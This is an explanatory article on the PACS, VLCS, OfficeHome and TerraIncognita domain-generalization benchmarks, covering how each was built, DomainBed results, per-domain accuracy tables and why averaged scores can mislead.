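# The PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita benchmarks: what they test under distribution shift and how to compare their results

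## Domain generalization and the four datasets

PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita are labelled image datasets that machine-learning researchers use to measure how well a model classifies images unlike those it trained on. Each dataset is divided into four domains, and the images within a domain share a source or a style. In the usual test, a model trains on three of the domains and then labels the images of the fourth. This task is called domain generalization.

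PACS is named for its four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Every image shows a dog, an elephant, a giraffe, a guitar, a horse, a house or a person. In one test, a network learns to name the object in the photos, paintings and cartoons, nearly all of which have colour and shading, and is then tested on sketches made of a few pencil lines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the paper behind the DomainBed test suite, found that a plain baseline model labelled 79.3% of the sketches correctly. When they held out the photos instead and trained on the other three domains, the figure was 97.2%. Much of that difference probably arises because the network had already been trained on a large collection of photographs before it was trained on PACS. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), who introduced PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain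 Generalization*, made a similar point about their own photo results. They considered photos the least useful domain to hold out, because photos are plentiful.

### Domains, shifts and two kinds of accuracy

The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y, which is roughly how often each combination of image and correct label occurs. A model trains on the source domains and is tested on the target domain, which is held out from training. A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions, which most learning algorithms assume are the same.

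The definition doesn't specify which part of the distribution changes. It could be the appearance of the images, the frequency of the labels, or the relationship between image and label. In the four datasets it is mainly the appearance, since a sketched horse is still a horse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) wrote in the first version of their paper that the domain "likely bears no information about the true image-to-label mapping". In TerraIncognita, the label frequencies shift along with the backgrounds. Its images come from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras fixed in one spot to record wild animals, and Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that each location had its own mix of species.

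In-distribution accuracy is the share of new images from the training domains that a model classifies correctly. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share for images from the target domain. Beery and her co-authors measured both for one classifier. It misclassified 19.06% of images at camera locations in its training data and 41.04% at new locations, so accuracy fell from about 81% to 59%.

Li and colleagues measured the drop differently. For each domain, they compared a model trained on that domain with a model trained only on the other three. The average drop was 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS. These figures are not directly comparable with the camera-trap ones. Beery's comparison tests the same model on different images, so some of the gap could arise because animals are harder to see in the new locations. Li's comparison avoids this problem by testing both models on the same domain,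 but the models differ in how many images they trained on as well as which ones.

### The baseline, the backbone and the score

The plain baseline in the PACS example is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled source domains. With three source domains, where domain k has n_k labelled images, ERM looks for the classifier f that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell\big(f(x_i^{(k)}),\,y_i^{(k)}\big)$$

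Here ℓ is a loss, a number that is large when the prediction for image x is far from its label y. This form, which Li and colleagues use, gives each domain equal weight however many images it holds. DomainBed's code has nearly the same effect. In the runs that Gupta and Sethi (2026) describe in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, each step of its update took 32 images from each source domain and computed a single loss over all 96. That loss doesn't depend on which domain an image came from. Most rival methods add something that does use the domains. CORAL, for example, pushes the network's internal features to have the same mean and covariance in every source domain.

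Hardly anyone trains these networks from scratch. Researchers usually start with a backbone, a network already trained on a much larger dataset, and train it further on the source domains. DomainBed's default is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, with a new final layer for the benchmark's classes. The choice of backbone affects accuracy even when the method stays the same. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ERM with ResNet-50 and with DeiT-S/16, a small transformer. Switching from ResNet-50 to the transformer raised accuracy from 66.6% to 72.2% on OfficeHome but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.0% on TerraIncognita.

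Leave-one-domain-out evaluation trains a separate network for each target domain, using the other three domains as sources, and the dataset's published score is the plain average of the four target accuracies. On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM scored 84.7% on art, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photos and 79.3% on sketches, which averages to 85.5%. The gap between the easiest target, photos, and the hardest, sketches, is about 18 points.

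Zhou and colleagues apply the term "domain generalization" to any split in which some domains train the model and the rest test it, with one source domain or several. *PAPT++* (2026) includes results on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome with one domain as the source and the other three as targets. A PACS average from that protocol covers twelve source-target pairs, each with far less varied training data, so it is not comparable with an ordinary leave-one-domain-out score.

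### Generalization and adaptation

Domain adaptation is a related task that uses some of the same datasets, but its methods train on images from the target domain, usually without their labels. In domain generalization, the model gets no images from the target domain during training. In the PACS example, an adaptation method would train on labelled photos, paintings and cartoons plus unlabelled sketches. It couldn't learn from the sketches alone which drawings are horses, but it could use them to adjust its features to how sketches look. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, also counts settings with a limited number of target labels as adaptation.

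That restriction came from a practical problem. Zhou and colleagues trace the task to a 2011 paper by Gilles Blanchard and co-authors on sorting the cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier trained on past patients did poorly on new ones, and collecting data from each new patient to retrain it was impractical. Krikamol Muandet and colleagues later coined the name "domain generalization". Without target data, a method has to assume that something stays constant across domains, such as the outline of a horse, and identify it from the source domains alone. Methods differ mostly in this assumption.

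OfficeHome shows why the distinction between adaptation and generalization matters when comparing scores. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset for adaptation. It defined twelve tasks, each with one labelled source domain and one unlabelled target domain, and its best method averaged 45.54%. Four years later, DomainBed's ERM averaged 66.5% on OfficeHome without any target images. The higher score is not evidence that ignoring the target domain helps, because ERM had three source domains instead of one and started from a stronger backbone.

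### What the four datasets contain

The class and image counts below are those of the DomainBed versions, which nearly all later work uses.

| Dataset | Year | Domains | Classes | Images | Original purpose | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 2017 | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 | domain generalization with larger shifts than photo-only datasets offered | style of depiction, from photograph to line drawing |
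| VLCS | 2013 | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 5 | 10,729 | study of bias between photo collections | the collection a photo comes from, and with it scene and viewpoint |
| OfficeHome | 2017 | art, clipart, product, real-world | 65 | 15,588 | unsupervised domain adaptation | style of depiction, and whether the object has a background |
| TerraIncognita | 2018 | camera locations L38, L43, L46 and L100 | 10 | 24,788 | recognizing animals at locations absent from training | camera location: background, lighting, camera type, mix of species |

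The VLCS domains were complete datasets before anyone combined them, unlike those of the other three benchmarks. The table gives the year of the paper by Chen Fang, Ye Xu and Daniel Rockmore, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite for VLCS. The idea goes back to slightly earlier work by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros on bias in photo collections. Zhou and colleagues recount Torralba and Efros's finding that a classifier for people, trained on Caltech101, scored 99.6% on Caltech101 and 11.8% on LabelMe. Both collections are now domains of VLCS.

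Li and colleagues built PACS partly because they were dissatisfied with such photo-only tests. They argued that if the target is another kind of photo, one could simply collect more photos, and that pretrained networks had already closed part of the gap. Sketches and paintings in a given style are scarce, so there is a better reason to want a model that generalizes without them.

Beery's original dataset has 57,868 images from twenty camera locations and fifteen animal classes, plus a label for empty frames. DomainBed's TerraIncognita benchmark keeps only four of those locations and ten classes. Results from the 2018 paper are therefore not directly comparable with "TerraIncognita" results from domain-generalization papers, even though both cite the same source.

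The number of classes is a poor guide to difficulty. In DomainBed, ERM scored 77.5% on VLCS (uniform guessing would score 20%), 85.5% on PACS (about 14%), 46.1% on TerraIncognita (10%) and 66.5% on OfficeHome (1.5%). It did better on OfficeHome's 65 kinds of household object than on TerraIncognita's ten classes of camera-trap picture, even though OfficeHome averages only about 60 images per class in each domain, against some 620 for TerraIncognita.

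### DomainBed

These datasets have been used as a set since July 2020, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz posted the first version of their paper. They argued that nobody could tell which domain-generalization methods worked, because new ones appeared every year and each was tested on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. To fix this, they released DomainBed, open-source software that runs every method under one procedure on seven datasets. It began with nine methods and had fourteen by the published version of 2021, where none beat a carefully tuned ERM by more than a point on average.

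The suite also includes three other datasets. DomainNet has six domains, including clipart, paintings and quick drawings. With 586,575 images in 345 classes, it is nearly ten times the size of the four main datasets combined. The other two are variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each domain, from 0 to 75 degrees. Colored MNIST colours them red or blue, and how well colour predicts the label differs between domains. This changes the link between image and label, which makes Colored MNIST a different sort of problem from PACS or VLCS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the two MNIST variants synthetic, because the experimenter knows exactly what changes, and the other five datasets real.

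Researchers still report results on these benchmarks, but rarely on the same selection. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) treats PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet as the five standard datasets. Nguyen and colleagues use the same list without VLCS. The experiments in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) include PACS for development and OfficeHome and TerraIncognita for evaluation. In October 2026, Gupta and Sethi used only the four datasets in the table and trained 384 models on them. Their ERM scored 85.88% on PACS, 77.19% on VLCS, 70.21% on OfficeHome and 47.13% on TerraIncognita, close to the 2021 figures except on OfficeHome.

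Papers often average over different datasets, so their averages are not always directly comparable. The 2021 DomainBed paper reports an average of 66.6% for ERM, while Nguyen and colleagues report 59.8%. The first average covers seven datasets, including Rotated MNIST, where nearly every method scores about 98%. The second covers only PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Averaging the 2021 scores over those four datasets gives 59.75%, so the two ERM baselines are practically the same.

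## PACS and OfficeHome: changes of visual style

PACS and OfficeHome both keep the object classes the same and change how the objects are depicted. Different groups built them for different purposes, and a percentage point of accuracy means something different on each.

### Building PACS

Li and colleagues based their criticism of photo-only datasets partly on a test with VLCS. They took AlexNet, an early eight-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on the pooled source domains. It averaged 72.0%, while the best earlier method designed for domain generalization had reached 68.6%. They concluded that the photo collections differed too little for special methods to add much. The comparison somewhat favored their baseline, because it could adjust all its layers while the older methods used features from a frozen network.

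PACS was meant to be a harder test, which required the same classes in several styles, so it uses classes that existing collections had in common. The photos came from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images. The sketches came from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, two collections of hand-drawn objects, and the paintings and cartoons came from Google Images. The collections shared seven classes, which is apparently why PACS has so few.

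The domains differ a good deal in size. The *Dataset Card for PACS* lists 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. The classes are uneven too. *RADAR* (2026) gives class counts for a training split that holds 90% of the images:

| Class | Images in the 90% split |
|---|---|
| dog | 1,555 |
| elephant | 1,486 |
| giraffe | 1,407 |
| horse | 1,384 |
| person | 1,299 |
| guitar | 1,000 |
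| house | 846 |

*Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes PACS as "simple and balanced". It is simple, but its classes are not balanced, with nearly twice as many images of dogs as of houses. A model that always answered "dog" would be right on about 17% of the dataset, against 14% for uniform guessing. The imbalance matters little when scores are above 80%.

Besides the average drop in accuracy, which was 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS, Li and colleagues measured the shift by comparing the images directly. They ran every image through a pretrained network, averaged the features within each domain, and rescaled that average into positive numbers that add up to one. For a target domain with distribution Q and three source domains with distributions P₁, P₂ and P₃, the shift is

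$$D_{\text{shift}}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\lambda_k\,\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,Q)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight λ_k corrects for differences in size between source domains. Averaged over the four possible targets, the shift was clearly larger on PACS than on VLCS. This second measure is crude because it reduces thousands of images to one average, so it misses differences in how varied each domain's images are. The fall in accuracy better indicates how much a method could gain.

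### Building OfficeHome

Venkateswara and colleagues instead criticized the existing datasets as too small for deep learning. Office, the standard dataset for domain adaptation, had about 4,100 images in 31 categories, and a variant called Office-Caltech had 2,533 images in 10.

According to Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Office-Home*, a crawler searched the web for around 120 kinds of object and collected more than 100,000 images for OfficeHome. The dataset's creators then removed images that didn't show the right object and dropped categories with too few images, which left 15,588 images in 65 categories. Art and real-world images came from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, clip art from several clip-art sites, and product images only from Amazon. The creators wrote that the hardest part was finding enough public-domain images in all four styles.

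In OfficeHome, product images show an object without a background, and real-world images are ordinary photographs. The art domain mixes sketches, paintings and ornaments, so it has no single style. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) describes the clip art as simplified, exaggerated illustrations on solid-colour backgrounds. The paper counts 2,427 art images, 4,365 clip-art images, 4,439 product images and 4,357 real-world images.

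Venkateswara and colleagues put OfficeHome's average at around 70 images per category. Three of the domains are close to that, with 67 or 68, but art has only 37. The smallest art category has 15 images, so one misclassified image lowers that category's accuracy by nearly seven points. Image sizes also vary. The smallest clip-art image is 18 pixels square, and the largest real-world photo is 6,500 by 4,900 pixels. DomainBed resizes every image to 224 by 224, which enlarges the smallest clip art about twelvefold in each dimension and removes most of the detail from the largest photos.

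On the twelve adaptation tasks OfficeHome was built for, the best method in the original paper was most accurate between the two kinds of photograph, at 62.5% from real-world to product images and 60.7% in the other direction. It was least accurate from product to art (29.9%) and from art to clip art (31.6%). Averaged over the three possible sources, its accuracy was 55.1% on real-world images, 51.7% on product images, 38.8% on clip art and 36.5% on art.

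When comparing OfficeHome scores, it helps to check how many classes the experimenters kept. *RADAR* used only 20 of the 65 classes, with 7,241 images in all, and left out easily confused ones such as pen, pencil and marker. Uniform guessing gets 5% accuracy on that version and 1.5% on the full one.

The full dataset also has labelling problems. Cleanlab, a company that sells software for finding label errors, ran its product on OfficeHome and reported hundreds of issues, including laptops labelled as computers and computers labelled as laptops. A vendor has reason to report many errors, and a few hundred would be only a few percent of the images. But the classes clearly overlap, since computer, laptop, monitor, keyboard and mouse are all separate classes and a photo of a desk could fairly belong to several of them. No method should be expected to reach 100% on this dataset, and the highest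 achievable accuracy isn't known exactly.

### Accuracy on each domain

The table lists each domain's size and the accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with that domain as the target, using ERM with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Dataset | Target domain | Images | Images per class | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo | 1,670 | 239 | 97.2% |
| PACS | art painting | 2,048 | 293 | 84.7% |
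| PACS | cartoon | 2,344 | 335 | 80.8% |
| PACS | sketch | 3,929 | 561 | 79.3% |
| OfficeHome | real-world | 4,357 | 67 | 76.6% |
| OfficeHome | product | 4,439 | 68 | 75.8% |
| OfficeHome | art | 2,427 | 37 | 61.3% |
| OfficeHome | clipart | 4,365 | 67 | 52.4% |

Every OfficeHome score is below every PACS score. OfficeHome is hard largely because a model has to tell 65 classes apart instead of seven, with about 240 images per class across all four domains, compared with about 1,430 in PACS. The lower scores don't mean that OfficeHome has the larger shift, and *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* describes its domain differences as subtler than those of PACS.

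Venkateswara and colleagues provide a rough check on this. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from a pretrained network and tested it within a single domain, without any shift. It scored 45.0% on art, 54.0% on clip art, 59.7% on real-world images and 66.4% on product images. Modern networks would do much better, so the absolute numbers are of little use now, but the order is informative. Clip art was nine points easier than art in this test, but it is nine points harder in DomainBed, where the model learns from the other three domains.

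The two domains are probably hard for different reasons. Art has few images in many styles, which hurts a classifier trained on art alone. Clip art images are fairly similar to each other but unlike those in the other domains. This explanation is reasonable but still a guess, because the two experiments used different networks.

A smaller confound for sketches in PACS is the amount of training data. Sketch is the largest domain, so holding it out leaves only 6,062 images for training, compared with 8,321 when photos are the target. This may account for some of the gap between the sketch and photo scores. The same explanation doesn't apply to clip art in OfficeHome, because its three source domains contain about as many images as those for product and real-world targets.

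### Which cues survive a change of style

A classifier can recognise a giraffe in a photo by the colour and texture of its coat, the background, and the outline with its long neck. A painting keeps most of this in a rougher form. A cartoon usually keeps the outline, perhaps exaggerated, and replaces texture with flat colour. A pencil sketch has only the outline and a few inner lines. PACS scores fall in the same order, from photos to paintings to cartoons to sketches, although pretraining on photographs also raises the photo scores.

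Ordinary training does not favor outlines over texture. The network learns whatever separates the classes in the source domains, and texture does that well in photos and paintings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list texture among the misleading cues that networks commonly learn, citing a 2018 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues that found ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards texture.

Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, ran an experiment that comes close to separating shape from texture. They trained a classifier on restyled copies of the source images. Their restyling tool, AdaIN, takes a content image c and a style image s and passes both through an encoder network. Each channel of the encoder responds to some visual pattern and produces a map f of where in the image that pattern occurs. AdaIN then shifts and rescales each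 map of c until it has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the matching map of s:

$$f_{cs}=\sigma(f_s)\,\frac{f_c-\mu(f_c)}{\sigma(f_c)}+\mu(f_s)$$

A decoder network turns the result back into an image. The layout of the maps still comes from c, so the object keeps its shape. The overall strength of each pattern comes from s and carries much of the texture and colour. A photo of a dog can therefore take on the look of a painted house and keep the label "dog". The style always came from another source image in the same training batch, never from a target image. If sketches were the target, for example, the network trained on dogs that looked like paintings and cartoons but not on sketched dogs.

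The table gives their results with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Target domain | Ordinary training | With restyled images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo | 95.83% | 94.95% | −0.88 |
| PACS | art painting | 77.28% | 82.73% | +5.45 |
| PACS | cartoon | 73.89% | 77.97% | +4.08 |
| PACS | sketch | 67.01% | 81.61% | +14.60 |
| OfficeHome | real-world | 75.72% | 75.00% | −0.72 |
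| OfficeHome | product | 73.50% | 72.95% | −0.55 |
| OfficeHome | art | 57.14% | 58.71% | +1.57 |
| OfficeHome | clipart | 46.96% | 52.33% | +5.37 |

Sketches and clip art gained the most, and all three photographic domains lost a little. This would be expected if the ordinary network relies on texture and colour, which work on photos but fail on drawings. Restyling makes those cues unreliable during training, so the network has to rely more on shape. Photos presumably lose accuracy because texture is useful there. The sizes of the gains on the two datasets are not comparable, because Cappio Borlino and colleagues restyled training images with a probability of 0.9 on PACS and 0.1 on OfficeHome.

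Milder changes to the images have a less clear effect. By default, DomainBed crops and flips its training images, varies their colours and turns one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM with and without these changes. With ResNet-50, the changes raised the PACS average from 83.2% to 85.5% but lowered the OfficeHome average from 67.7% to 66.5%. With ResNet-18, they lowered both slightly. Recognising household objects may depend more on colour than recognising animals does, but the test can't show this because it didn't separate cropping from colour changes.

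OfficeHome's product and real-world images allow a natural test of how the background affects accuracy, since both are photographs and differ mainly in whether there is anything behind the object. Accuracy is almost the same on the two as target domains, at 75.8% for product images and 76.6% for real-world ones, which suggests that losing the background does little harm. It may do some, though, because product images were nearly seven points easier to classify than real-world ones when models were trained and tested on the same domain, and that advantage disappears when they are the target.

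Li and colleagues found another sign that sketches differ most from the other domains. Their method gives each source domain its own version of the network's weights, built from shared components, which shows how much the domains share at each layer. The domains shared a lot in the first three layers, which typically detect edges and simple patterns, and little in the last three, which combine features into a decision. In the fifth layer, the sources shared the most when sketches were the target and the sources were photos, paintings and cartoons. A network trained without sketches can therefore learn features that suit three fairly similar domains but suit sketches less well.

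### What an average hides

If a new method changes the four target accuracies by Δ₁ to Δ₄, the published average changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3+\Delta_4}{4}$$

A one-point gain in the PACS average can therefore be one point on every domain, or four points on one domain and nothing elsewhere. The second is common. CORAL, the method that matches feature statistics across source domains, beat ERM by 0.7 points on PACS in DomainBed, and the gain came from one domain:

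| PACS run | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 20 hyperparameter trials | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| CORAL, 20 hyperparameter trials | 88.3% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| ERM, 100 hyperparameter trials | 86.6% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 77.8% | 85.2% |

CORAL was 3.6 points better than ERM on paintings, slightly worse on cartoons and sketches, and level on photos. Even the gain on paintings looks doubtful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the ERM experiment with 100 random settings of the hyperparameters (the learning rate and similar choices) for each target domain, instead of 20 (last row). ERM's accuracy on paintings rose to 86.6%, which removes about half of CORAL's lead there, though its average fell slightly. On OfficeHome, CORAL's average lead over ERM was larger, at 2.2 points, and it led on all four domains: by 4.0 points on art,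 2.0 on clip art, 0.7 on product images and 1.8 on real-world images. A lead on every domain is harder to attribute to luck in one hyperparameter search.

Many of the largest gains on PACS come from the sketch domain. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) reports an average accuracy of 85.6% for a method that trains on transformed images, nearly two points above any of its baselines. Its lead on sketches was nearly seven points. A seven-point gain on one of the four domains adds 1.75 points to the average, so the other three together contributed almost nothing. DomainBed's ERM scores about the same, at 85.5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the 85.6% result and still calls it the best known on PACS, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had listed a published score of 87.8% in 2021.

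Two methods can also have nearly the same average but very different accuracy on individual domains. In published PACS results, MetaReg, which learns a penalty term that helps a model trained on one domain do well on another, averaged 83.6%. DMG, which learns a separate mask over the network's weights for each source domain, averaged 83.4%. On sketches, however, MetaReg scored 70.3% and DMG 78.3%. MetaReg made up the difference with higher scores on the other three domains, mainly on paintings. DMG is therefore clearly the better choice for line drawings, despite its slightly lower average.

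Photos distort the PACS average more subtly. ERM already gets 97.2% of them right, so a perfect score would add only 0.7 points to the average. DomainBed tests on 80% of the target domain, or about 1,340 photos, and ERM gets roughly 37 of them wrong. Photos account for 2.8 of the 58 percentage points of error that ERM leaves across the four PACS domains, and cartoons and sketches together account for 40. No OfficeHome domain is this close to a perfect score. ERM's errors there add up to 134 points, of which the easiest target accounts for 23.

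A method can still beat a weak baseline on photos. In the original PACS experiments, uDICA, an older method that used frozen features, averaged 68.0%, compared with 67.1% for ordinary training. It was four points better on photos but three points worse on sketches. Li and colleagues attributed its photo score to the features, which came unaltered from a network tuned for photo recognition. A reader who looked only at the averages would have thought uDICA was better on unfamiliar styles.

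Weighting the domains equally also makes each image in a small domain count for more than each image in a large one. PACS has more than twice as many sketches as photos, so correcting 13 photos raises the average about as much as correcting 31 sketches. Pooling all the images and counting each one once would lower ERM's score on PACS from 85.5% to about 83.8%. On OfficeHome, it would raise the score from 66.5% to about 67.2%, because the hard art domain is small. Both methods are valid, but a pooled score can't be compared directly with one averaged over domains.

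For PACS, a paper should at least report the sketch and cartoon accuracies next to the average, and a gain in the average that comes from photos should count for little. For OfficeHome, the average is less misleading, but the clip art and art accuracies are still the ones to read first.

### Does anyone need a cartoon classifier?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned their own benchmarks, writing that most datasets in the field do not reflect realistic situations. They argued that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them, and asked why anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only realistic photos. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more useful tests.

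The objection is strong, and the original PACS results support it. Li and colleagues' method raised accuracy by about 2 points over ordinary training, from 67.1% to 69.2%. Training on the target domain raised it by about 20 points on average. That training used most of the domain, so the figure overstates the gain from a few hundred labelled cartoons, but that gain could be well below 20 points and still exceed 2.

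One argument for PACS is that images in some styles are scarce. That may be true of a particular painter's work, but it describes PACS poorly. Sketches are its largest domain, because two big sketch collections already existed, and photos are its smallest. The argument works better if PACS is treated as a model of some other problem than if it is applied to any of the benchmark's actual domains.

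The standard test is a poorer fit for the second question, about learning from photos alone. When cartoons are the target, the network trains on photos, paintings and sketches, and only 22% of the training images are photos. It learns each class in three styles and has to recognize it in a fourth. This is a more reasonable task, and people do it easily. One of Li and colleagues' stated aims was a model that shares meaning across styles more like a person does.

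The better argument for these datasets is that a change of style makes a fairly clean experiment. The labels keep their meaning, so a change in labelling can't explain a fall in accuracy. We also know roughly which cues each domain removes, so a low score suggests a likely cause. If a network does well on photos and badly on sketches, it probably relied on texture or colour, and the restyling experiment shows that this can be tested and partly fixed. By contrast, a fall in accuracy between two hospitals could come from the scanners, the patients or the way doctors assign labels, and it might take months to find out which.

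PACS is only a fairly clean test of style change, because its domains contain different horses, in different poses and numbers, rather than the same horse in four styles. The restyled photos come closer to a controlled comparison, since the object stays fixed while its texture changes.

A gain on sketches or clip art is decent evidence that a method makes a network rely less on surface appearance, but weak evidence that it will help in hospitals or on roads, where the shift may have nothing to do with texture. PACS is also less useful for ranking the strongest models now that networks pretrained on captioned images score close to the maximum.

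## VLCS and TerraIncognita: changes of photographic source and camera location

PACS and OfficeHome change how an object is depicted, while VLCS and TerraIncognita contain only photographs. The VLCS domains differ in who collected the photographs and for what purpose, and the TerraIncognita domains differ in camera location. Shifts like these are probably more common in practice than a move from photos to sketches, but they are harder to interpret because several uncontrolled factors change at once.

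### Dataset bias

VLCS goes back to a finding that photo collections differ systematically, even when their makers tried to sample the visual world fairly. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) drew 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a linear classifier to predict which collection an image came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

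Some of this comes from subject matter, since one collection may hold mostly city streets and another mostly landscapes. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped images of cars from five collections. The classifier picked the right collection for 61% of the cars, while guessing would get 20%. Cars in Caltech101 mostly appear from the side and cars in PASCAL VOC from unusual angles. SUN09 and LabelMe cars look alike, except that small objects often hide part of a LabelMe car. These four collections later became the domains of VLCS.

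Torralba and Efros suggested several causes of dataset bias. Collectors choose images in different ways, for example by searching the web for a keyword. Photographers tend to capture an object in the same way, usually in the centre of the frame, and an image search for "mug" returns mostly mugs with the handle on the right. Labellers may call the same object a "painting" or a "picture". Datasets also differ in which other objects they contain, which affects what a classifier learns to treat as "not a car".

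To see how much this matters, they trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. The table gives their average precision at finding images that contain a person, for the four VLCS collections. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks images with a person above images without one. Each test used 50 images with a person and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5.

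| Trained on | Tested on SUN09 | Tested on LabelMe | Tested on PASCAL VOC | Tested on Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 6.8 |
| LabelMe | 11.0 | 26.6 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.9 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| Caltech101 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 99.6 |

The Caltech101 classifier's often-quoted fall from 99.6 to 11.8 is in average precision, so it can't be compared with the accuracies in DomainBed. The PASCAL VOC classifier did better on Caltech101 than on PASCAL VOC itself, which suggests that people are easy to find in Caltech101.

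Classifiers trained on SUN09 and LabelMe barely beat a random ranking on Caltech101, probably in part because the pictures are framed differently. Caltech101 is object-centred, so a typical image shows one thing, large and in the middle. SUN09 and LabelMe are scene-centred. A typical image shows a whole street or room, and the labelled object may be small, off to one side or partly hidden. Torralba and Efros noted that classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC generally scored higher on object-centred collections than on scene-centred ones. Scenes were also better training material when the task was to locate each person within the image. Detectors trained on SUN09 and LabelMe scored 52.1 and 57.9 on Caltech101, while the one trained on Caltech101 scored only 24.6 on SUN09 and 18.1 on LabelMe. One likely reason is that Caltech101 does not train a detector to find people in cluttered images.

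Torralba and Efros also estimated what an image is worth outside its own collection. Write AP for average precision, with the training collection as the subscript and the test collection as the superscript. If n is the number of training images, the value α of an image from collection i, for a classifier that has to work on collection j, satisfies

$$\mathrm{AP}_{j}^{\,j}(n)=\mathrm{AP}_{i}^{\,j}(n/\alpha)$$

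Torralba and Efros estimated that, for detecting cars in PASCAL VOC, a LabelMe image was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL image, so about four LabelMe images are needed to match one PASCAL image. A Caltech101 image was worth nothing. They described the value of existing datasets for real-world use as "better than nothing, but not by much" and wrote that Caltech101 "should have been retired long ago", but two years later it became one of the four datasets in VLCS.

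### How VLCS came together

Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, then trained on several biased collections at once. They gave each collection d a linear classifier with weights w + Δ_d, where w is shared by all collections and Δ_d captures what is specific to d. Only w is useful for a collection the model has never seen. Li and colleagues extended this idea to deep networks in the method they introduced with PACS.

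In 2013 Fang, Xu and Rockmore learned a measure of distance between images under which each image's nearest neighbours include images of the same class from every training collection. If that works, a dog from Caltech101 ends up close to a dog from LabelMe. The method needs collections with classes in common, and the four they combined share five: bird, car, chair, dog and person. VLCS takes its name from the initials of PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09.

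All four VLCS datasets were among the six collections in the cross-dataset test. The other two were MSRC and ImageNet. ImageNet's absence from VLCS is convenient, because nearly every backbone is now pretrained on it.

VLCS is an easier test than the table above suggests. Every image belongs to one of the five classes, with no "none of these" option, so a classifier never has to tell a street with a car from an empty street. This removes most of the bias that comes from what a collection counts as "not a car". Much of the remaining difference comes from using networks pretrained on ImageNet and training them further on three collections instead of one.

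### Class balance and accuracy in VLCS

Each VLCS domain has one folder of images per class. The table lists the folder sizes, the accuracy of always predicting "person", and the accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Target domain | Bird | Car | Chair | Dog | Person | All | Always "person" | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 237 | 123 | 118 | 67 | 870 | 1,415 | 61.5% | 97.7% |
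| LabelMe | 80 | 1,209 | 89 | 43 | 1,235 | 2,656 | 46.5% | 64.3% |
| SUN09 | 21 | 933 | 1,036 | 31 | 1,261 | 3,282 | 38.4% | 73.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | 330 | 699 | 428 | 420 | 1,499 | 3,376 | 44.4% | 74.6% |

Always answering "person" gives an average accuracy of 47.7% over the four VLCS domains, a more useful baseline than the 20% from uniform guessing. ERM averages 77.5%, about 30 points higher. On LabelMe, ERM is only 18 points more accurate than always answering "person".

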